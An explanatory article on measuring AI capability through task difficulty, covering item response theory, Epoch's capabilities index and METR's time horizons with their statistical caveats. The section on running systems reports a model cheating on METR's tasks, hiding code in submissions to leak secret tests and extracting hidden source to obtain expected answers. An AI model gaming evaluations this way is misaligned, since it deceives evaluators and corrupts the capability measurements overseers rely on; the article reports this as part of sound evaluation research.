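These results are good, especially for new benchmarks, where predictions are most useful. However, they come from question answering, and mostly from models that are now quite old. The rubrics cover only text, and their top category is "5 or above", for which the researchers had few good questions. To complete the curves, they assumed that every model would fail completely at level 20 and gave this assumption half of the total weight in each fit. An ability score of 4 is therefore based mainly on observed results, but a score well above 5 depends heavily on the assumption. The strongest current models probably score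 in that upper range on many scales, so the rubrics would need higher levels to distinguish between them.

### Predicting difficulty from the description

Predicting a task's difficulty without running any agents on it would take even fewer tokens. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that measuring the difficulty of 100 tasks by running each one ten times would take about 100 million tokens. Their method would take about four million.

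It works like this:

1. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a description of the task and writes down some reasoning about it.
2. Five smaller models read the reasoning and calculate how uncertain they are about each next token. If many continuations seem plausible, the uncertainty is high.
3. A statistical program combines these measurements with others, such as the length of the description and how much the five models disagree.
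4. It predicts how hard the task is compared with other tasks in the same benchmark. The researchers trained it on difficulties that they had already estimated with IRT.

The rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty was 0.399 for tasks from benchmarks the program had seen in training, and 0.225 for tasks from unfamiliar benchmarks. Length alone gave about 0.1 in both cases. In another version of the experiment, the program correctly ordered about 68% of pairs of tasks from familiar benchmarks and 60% from unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 50%. These predictions could help someone adding tasks to an existing benchmark decide which to try first, but they are much too weak to show that an untested task is beyond a system's abilities.

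Krsteski and Meyer also found that a popular way of scoring such predictions makes them look better than they are. It compares successful attempts with failed ones, like the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, but it mixes attempts by different agents. Giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark scored 0.806, even though this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues scored the predictions for each model separately, so differences between models don't inflate their figures, but differences between benchmarks still could, at least when the predictor has seen those benchmarks before.

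Wrong predictions can also help identify flawed tasks. If agents find a task much harder than its description suggests, the task may be broken. If they find it much easier, they may have seen the answer in training. Krsteski and Meyer checked two tasks that the OpenAI audit had discussed. Agents solved the first only 9% of the time, although its predicted difficulty was close to average. The auditors had found that its description left out necessary information. The second was easier than predicted, and the auditors had cited it as a task that models had seen before. Both results fit this explanation, but two tasks picked for this purpose don't show how often the method would work.

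### From IRT difficulty to human time

IRT gives difficulties for thousands of tasks but in units that mean nothing to most people, while human times are easy to understand but expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues join the two. They applied IRT, with a discrimination for each task, to METR's tasks and four other benchmarks together. For METR's tasks they also had human times, which let them draw a line relating the two:

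log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

In the fitted line, difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. If one task takes ten minutes, a task three units harder should take 10 × 2.26³ minutes, or nearly two hours.

The researchers then used the line to estimate human times for tasks in the other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates rose from one time category to the next, as they should. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the time the fastest human team had needed, although the R² was only 0.45. The method did better than converting plain success rates into times, which gave estimates that were much too short, or asking the language models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, whose guesses were too long.

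Estimates within a factor of two are accurate enough for many purposes. But on Cybench the researchers left out every challenge that no model had solved, because IRT can't give those a reliable difficulty. The good result therefore applies to the easier part of the benchmark, and extending the line to tasks far beyond what models can do would be risky.

The method seems to work even when many results are missing. The researchers had results for only 51% of the possible model-task pairs. When they deleted half of these results and recalculated the difficulties, the new values had a rank correlation of more than 0.97 with the old ones.

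Liu and colleagues also calculated that the length of tasks leading models can solve with 50% success, measured by the time people need for them, has been doubling about every six months. METR gets a similar figure, about seven months, by fitting a curve directly to human times. Liu and colleagues call this independent validation, which slightly overstates it because their calculation also uses METR's tasks and times. But the agreement does suggest that the trend doesn't depend on one method of calculation.

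### Merging many benchmarks into one index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses the mathematics of IRT but treats a whole benchmark as one task. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope.

The index's main advantage is that it can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model took benchmarks A and B, and a new one took benchmarks C and D. If some other models took both B and C, their scores show how much harder C is than B, which makes it possible to compare the old model with the new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

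Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope by comparing two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a steep slope, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a shallow one. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and a model with a capability of 150 should score 72% and 59%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

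The index lacks a unit that people can interpret. Epoch AI says its values are "meaningless by themselves", although comparisons between models make sense. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, whereas GPT-5 had about 2.65 points on the scale Ho and colleagues originally used. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. This gives the points some meaning, but the relationship may change.

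Epoch says that a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve of the same basic form. A somewhat different curve might fit the data about as well and put the models in almost the same order, but with different distances between them. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the distances. Even the order can depend on the choice of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Epoch ranked Gemini 3 Pro first.

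The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and made it for simplicity. Their predictions were too low for some of Anthropic's Claude models on a programming benchmark and too high for several of them on a benchmark that includes images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues also think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them so far.

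A single score is seriously limited as a measure of alignment-relevant capabilities. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field. A model that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else could therefore look harmless on the general index. Epoch publishes separate indices for cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics, which reduce this problem in those fields, but it has none for many other abilities that might matter, such as persuasion.

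| Method | What it needs | Unit | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Skilled people to do the task | Minutes or hours | Costly and noisy; impossible if no person has done the task |
| Share of people who succeed | A large sample of people | Percentage, or levels based on it | Depends on who takes part; confuses rare skills with hard ones |
| Algorithmic complexity | A rule that generates the answer, and a model to rate it | Bits | Covers only series so far; depends on the rating model |
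| Item response theory | Results of many systems on overlapping tasks | Points on an arbitrary scale | Unreliable for unsolved tasks; broken tasks look hard |
| Demand rubrics | Written rubrics and a language model to apply them | Levels from 0 to "5 or above" on eighteen scales | Covers only text; too few levels for the strongest models |
| Prediction from the description | Descriptions, and past results for training | Difficulty relative to the same benchmark | Weak, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks |
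| IRT converted to human time | IRT results and some timed tasks | Estimated minutes or hours | Unreliable for tasks that no system has solved |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores of many models on overlapping benchmarks | Index points | Points mean little alone; can hide specialised abilities |

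## How does a time horizon turn task difficulty into a measure of capability?

A time horizon describes an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR's main figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which it expects a system to succeed half the time. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, discusses what such a figure means in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

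### Choosing and timing the tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. The tasks come with complete instructions, and a computer can check the results.

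A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. By the same rule, 100,000 person-years of strawberry research would not be a 100,000-year task, since a thousand people could share it. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone familiar with the earlier attempts can understand.

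METR then pays professionals to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top hundred universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Because they are new to the project, METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

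METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, leaving out those who failed. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one person needs an hour and another needs 16 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 8.5 hours. Four hours is two doublings from each person's time, so it is the midpoint when time is measured in doublings, as on METR's curve. The geometric mean also keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

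### Running the system and catching it cheating

After elicitation on a small practice set, METR runs the system six times on each task in the main set, for roughly a thousand runs in total. Each run has a time limit and a token limit.

METR then has to decide which successes to count. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

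Suppose a system solves a task honestly in two of six runs, fails honestly in one and cheats in three. Its success rate is 33% if the testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they exclude those runs, and 83% if they count them as successes. METR said that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

None of these choices is clearly right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without it. The measure of capability therefore also depends on a model's propensity to cheat. METR thinks that the prompts in the agent software can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

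### Fitting the curve

The result of all this is a table with a human time and a success rate for every task. For each system, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the table:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes in minutes, and "log" is the natural logarithm. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. α measures how good the system is overall, and β measures how fast its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each time the human time doubles, the log of the odds falls by β.

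This is the same kind of curve as in item response theory, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans to complete. METR assumes that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Fithian (2026) drops this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* because it fits part of the range badly.

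At the 50% horizon, H, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero. So α must equal β · log₂(H), and the formula becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(H / t)

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6. To find its 80% horizon:

1. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39.
2. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours.
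3. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of 4 hours, or 48 minutes.

A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than a 4-hour task, so the log-odds of success are −1.2, which is a 23% chance.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% one, although many people would want that much reliability before trusting a system with important work. In this example, the 99% horizon would be only about 71 seconds. To measure it, METR would need many more very short tasks, and even a few broken ones would ruin the result. If one task in fifty were impossible because of a mistake in its grader, even a perfect system would score only 98%.

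### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model. He supposes that a system has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, with minutes counted in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute that it survives. The chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/H)

With the same 50% horizon of 4 hours, the system has a one-in-two chance of getting through the first four hours of a task, and another one-in-two chance of getting through the next four. The 80% horizon is about 77 minutes, compared with 48 minutes on METR's curve. The two models agree at 4 hours but nowhere else:

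| Human time of the task | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 64 hours | 8% | 0.002% |

Ord's model has one parameter to estimate, whereas METR's curve has two. It suits work in which any mistake makes the whole task fail and mistakes are equally likely throughout. It fits less well if systems notice and fix their mistakes, or if some tasks of a given length are much harder than others.

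The difference matters most for long tasks, which also matter most for catastrophic risk. Suppose someone argues that a system with a 4-hour horizon is safe because it can't carry out a hacking campaign that would take a person 64 hours. The system would almost never succeed under Ord's model, but it would succeed about one time in twelve under METR's curve. At that rate, someone who could make twenty independent attempts would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

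However, attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, six runs would all come out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. So a 50% horizon reflects the mixture of tasks more than luck on a given one, and repeated attempts will often not help. This is a problem for reading either formula literally, because tasks of the same length don't all have the same chance of success.

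### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete, using the time the task takes people as the measure of difficulty. People often mistake it for how long the system can work without supervision. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A system might therefore take an hour to finish a task that takes a person four. It might also work unattended for days on a task it has no chance of completing.

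A system with an 8-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job with an eight-hour working day. It fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, and the people METR timed were new to the tasks. Most jobs also involve other people and produce results that are hard to score automatically. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) similarly puts the horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google far below extrapolations of METR's chart.

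The time horizon also applies mainly to software. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If they ranged over a factor of a thousand, a system with a 4-hour horizon in its best field would have a horizon of about 14 seconds in its worst. A software horizon is therefore decent evidence about abilities that rely on software, such as some parts of hacking and AI research, but very weak evidence about an ability like persuasion.

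### From minutes to hours

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing about 3.3-fold each year. Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at some date, but steady doubling fitted the data much better. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, was not useful because the data showed no levelling off from which to estimate the ceiling.

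METR updated its set of tasks in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which left 228. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had errors in their scoring. METR then measured 14 models again:

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
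| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but the change shows that a horizon of two hours and 18 minutes, for example, is only a rough estimate.

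METR had also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the switch affected results, it ran five models on the original tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because of how that set-up prompted them. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6 minutes with Inspect. On the new tasks, the software made very little difference for the three models METR compared. Most of the changes in the table therefore come from the change of tasks and from random variation between runs.

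The new tasks had a larger effect on the trend. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the line through them became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 rather than testing those models again.

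METR's data show the time horizon doubling every seven months or every three months, depending on the period measured. After a year, a 5-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours at the slower rate and 80 hours at the faster one. The faster rate covers more recent models, but fewer of them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so measure a slightly different trend.

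The doubling time is still less sensitive than the horizons to errors in METR's human times. If those times were all double the true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under various treatments of the human times, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

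### Running out of long tasks

The original set had 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and Time Horizon 1.1 has 31. The new tasks narrowed the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, lowering the top of its margin of error from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But 26 of the 31 long tasks had only estimated human times. METR had measured the times for the other 5, down from 6 in the original set.

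AI systems soon outgrew the new set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a January 2026 forecast that went wrong within weeks. Cotra had guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the exact number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

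METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample from its tasks and runs, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitting the curve each time. The interval shows how much the horizon varies between samples. It gets very wide when a system succeeds at most of the tasks, because there are then few or no tasks near the 50% point, and METR has to extend the curve to reach it.

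For example, suppose that a system succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and there is little good data on longer ones. If β is 0.8, its 50% horizon is about 13 hours. If β is 0.6, it is about 20 hours, and if β is 0.4, it is about 44 hours. All three curves predict the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Only results on longer tasks could show which curve is right, and when there are few of them, one or two odd results can change the estimate of β considerably.

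In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the low end is well above the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so there had clearly been progress since late 2025. But the interval overlaps so much with the one for Opus 4.6 that the horizons hardly distinguish the two newer models. METR warned at this point that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

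A saturated test makes it particularly hard to judge risk. While the horizons were short, METR could say with some confidence that a system was very unlikely to complete a week-long project by itself. For Mythos Preview, the margin of error included a 50% horizon of 55 hours, which is longer than most people's working week. The test could no longer support the argument that the system was unable to complete such a project, but it couldn't show that the system was able to either.

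METR's chart also has gaps, because METR doesn't test every model and sometimes publishes a result long after it began the measurement. A model's absence from the chart is therefore not evidence about what it can do. In mid-2026, for example, METR still had not published horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Why METR can't just add longer tasks

Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took METR's contractors eight hours or less, as METR noted in its February report. Timing people on longer tasks costs more. Suppose that METR wants three successful attempts at each task and pays $100 an hour. A ten-minute task costs $50. A forty-hour task costs $12,000, or about $24,000 if half the people fail after a full week of work. Fifty tasks at that higher price would cost $1.2 million, not counting the cost of designing them. These prices are only an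 illustration, but at any hourly rate, a forty-hour task costs 240 times as much to time as a ten-minute one.

Long tasks are also harder to write. A week of real work usually involves asking colleagues questions, changing the plan and settling for something imperfect, but METR's tasks had to be self-contained, with a result that a computer could score. When a system has to produce more, there are more good solutions that the grader's author didn't anticipate and more ways to cheat. Mistakes in long tasks are also expensive, because fixing them may mean timing people again.

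Meanwhile, AI systems keep improving. If horizons double every four months, tasks four times as long will stay hard enough to measure new systems for only eight months longer. Another eight months would require tasks four times as long again. If the original tasks took eight hours, these would take 128 hours each, more than three working weeks. METR would have to start timing people on them long before it knew which systems they would test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete.

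### The update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues at METR published a new version of the time horizon measure on 20 November 2026. Its task set, TH2, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of the human times in TH2 are estimates rather than timings of people doing the tasks. This makes it practical to include long tasks, since an expert can estimate that a task would take three weeks without spending three weeks on it.

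The strongest systems have reached time horizons of about a working week. Faisal, relaying a report by The Information, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold in a year. If the working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, such a system would fail about half of week-long tasks. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours.

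The new figures fit the old ones fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR first published a figure in December 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. Going from there to 40 hours in eleven months takes 2.9 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. This check is rough because it compares different sets of tasks, but it makes it less likely that the switch to TH2 alone created the growth.

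It is less clear that progress has sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, which would make the new figure of 3.6 months a slight acceleration. But the original paper's figure was seven months, and four months is closer to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023. METR's estimate for models released since 2024 was just under three months (89 days), which is faster than the new figure. The safest reading is that horizons have been doubling every three to four and a half months for some time, with no slowdown visible on the longer tasks.

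The reliability of the new numbers depends on the accuracy of the estimated human times. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, the horizons would change but the doubling time would not, whereas an error that grew with task length would change both. Suppose the estimates are right for four-hour tasks, but tasks labelled as 40 hours really take people 20. A system whose measured horizon went from 4 hours to 40 would seem to have doubled it 3.3 times, when the true figure was only 2.3. A true doubling time of just over five months would then look like 3.6 months. The error could also go the other way, because people often underestimate how long a big project will take. If METR's experts did so, the systems are better than the chart suggests.

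Kinniment and colleagues also report an index called the MCI, with its own statistical model. An index like Epoch AI's doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans, but most people find its points harder to interpret than hours.

METR has also begun to rely more on a few very hard tasks. In September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on only five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The November update also includes a few tasks that call for judgement, and the systems did much worse on these than on checkable work.

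Unlike the time horizon, this approach lets METR test an alignment-relevant capability directly instead of inferring it from the length of software tasks. With only five tasks, METR can also study closely what a system did and why it failed. But five tasks are too few to fit a reliable curve, and the results are harder to compare from year to year. METR also said that its summary did not assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 had any particular alignment properties.

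## Is work that takes people longer also harder for AI systems?

On METR's software tasks, work that takes people longer is usually harder for AI systems too. The time a skilled person needs is a good guide to which of those tasks an AI system will fail, except on one part of METR's scale, where it works badly. In some other kinds of work, it is a poor guide throughout. Time horizons depend on this link, because if five-hour tasks were no harder for AI systems than half-hour ones, a system that progressed from half-hour tasks to five-hour tasks would have achieved very little.

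### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Their simpler model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, θ is the system's ability and t is the human time in minutes. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It can bend freely as long as it never goes down, and it has the same shape for every system. The slope β is also the same for all of them. If f came out as a straight line, this would be METR's curve with one common slope.

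Their other model estimates a separate difficulty b for each task, as item response theory does:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β · b

b = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

METR's tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and a whole family may be harder for AI systems than its human times suggest. The family effect captures this, and the task effect captures whatever is peculiar to a single task. The model also accounts for repeated runs, which tend to have the same outcome. If runs were independent, a curve like METR's would predict that all of a system's runs on a task have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so another run on the same task adds less information than an independent run would.

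In both models, f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For AI systems, the 25-minute tasks in this collection are barely harder than the three-minute ones, so a small gain in ability can raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty on the flat part and one unit elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings, as does raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two jumps look the same size on METR's chart, but the first requires a gain of about 0.7 units and the second a gain of 3.3.

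A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to better, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested its predictions. They split the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group using models fitted to the other four. Both models beat the straight line on all twelve accuracy scores. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the finding changes the account of past AI progress more than the estimates for recent systems.

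METR's chart may show ability well even if its labels in minutes are partly wrong. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from their second model and rescaled them to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and visibly closer to them than the model's own horizons were. A system's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, so one flat stretch has little effect on it.

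### Conditions for trusting the measure

Construct validity means that a score measures what people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging it in a measure like the time horizon:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that people care about?
2. Do one ability per system and one difficulty per task describe the results well, or would more numbers fit much better?
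3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and do the testers measure it accurately?
4. Does human time predict which tasks the systems fail?
5. Does the same multiple of the horizon mean the same gain everywhere on the scale?

In their own work, they test only the questions about prediction and equal gains, and assume favourable answers to the others. On METR's tasks, the time a task takes people predicts AI success well overall but poorly in the flat stretch, which is also why equal multiples of that time don't mean equal gains there.

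Nguyen and Fithian advise anyone who publishes time horizons to include two more charts. One plots each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans, so that readers can see any flat or steep parts. The other shows each system's chance of success on tasks of 15 seconds, one minute, four minutes and so on up to 16 hours. Where two of these lines run close together, as the lines for 4 and 15 minutes do, the longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI systems. If the charts show that human time tracks difficulty poorly, they suggest plotting ability instead of time horizons, even though the results would no longer be in minutes.

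This is good advice and requires no new data. It will matter more as tasks get longer. The tasks they analysed stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line after that. The task set Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November goes well beyond 30 hours. Going from a 16-hour to a 160-hour horizon could be a huge improvement or a fairly modest one, depending on the shape of f at lengths where there is still little data.

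### How far the horizons move

Alexander Barry of METR examined several other assumptions in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). In one experiment, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the results, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

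Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that a system that gets better at tasks it usually fails can get a lower 80% horizon. This can happen because METR fits each system's success curve with only two numbers, so the top and bottom of the curve can't move separately. The 80% horizon is therefore a weak basis for claims about reliability.

Barry tried about a dozen other curves on Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2, both well within METR's very wide margins of error. The choice of tasks mattered more. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research engineering tasks that the model did extremely well on. The same change made a difference of 5 to 10% for most other models.

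The human times are also noisy. By Barry's estimate, 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Among the tasks labeled as longest, overestimates should be more common than underestimates, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. Barry's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

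Another error probably has the opposite effect and makes the horizons too short. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, which leaves out evidence that a task is long, such as someone giving up after six hours. The pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis of 29 November 2026 found doubling times stable to within 10%, calculated that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The possible shift by a factor of 2.3 comes from the same reanalysis. The horizons would move that far, up or down, if METR's times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. This is a plausible worst case, but nobody has shown that the times are that far off.

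Even the doubling time could be biased if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals. The times recorded for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

People's failures also make a 50% success rate an odd standard for comparing AI systems with people. The online post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR probably understates progress towards human level by requiring the same success rate at every task length. If half of all professionals fail a certain week-long task, a system that succeeds half the time already does as well as they do. But the post admits that horizon estimates of this kind depend heavily on the human baselines, which are sparsest for long tasks.

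### Other fields, and questions that are easy for people

METR looked beyond its own tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found that horizons differed between fields. In tests of video understanding, as Nguyen and Fithian recount, human time had little correlation with AI success, and METR doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. This isn't very surprising, since a question about a two-hour film may take a person two hours only because the film is that long. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted AI success only weakly across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

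A critic in a discussion at Transformer, an AI news site, doubts that similar growth in other fields confirms METR's trend. The critic argues that many of the human times in those benchmarks are guesses, that the tasks are unrealistic in the same ways, and that AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. These are fair reasons not to count each field as independent evidence, but they are weaker reasons to dismiss the differences between fields, since shared errors would tend to make the fields look more alike.

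Some tasks are easy for people but still difficult for AI systems, such as the object counting that Bengio and colleagues mention. A person can see at a glance what is in a picture, so such a task rates as very easy when difficulty is measured by human time. For a system that interprets images poorly, it may be harder than a programming task that takes a person an hour, and no single scale of human time can represent that reversal.

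### Messy work and automatic checks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues rated each task on 16 kinds of "messiness" that they expected to be common in real work and to affect AI agents. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would suggest. So tasks that take people the same time can differ predictably in difficulty for AI systems, and real work tends to be harder for them than METR's tasks of the same length.

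In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems sorted into rough time categories. They again found exponential growth, but with a shorter doubling time. They thought this was because the benchmark's time labels were too low for the easier problems. Such an error exaggerates the difference in human time between easier and harder problems, which makes progress look faster than it was.

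Whether an AI system succeeds at a task can depend as much on how testers score the result as on how long the task takes people. METR later asked software maintainers to judge AI solutions to SWE-bench problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

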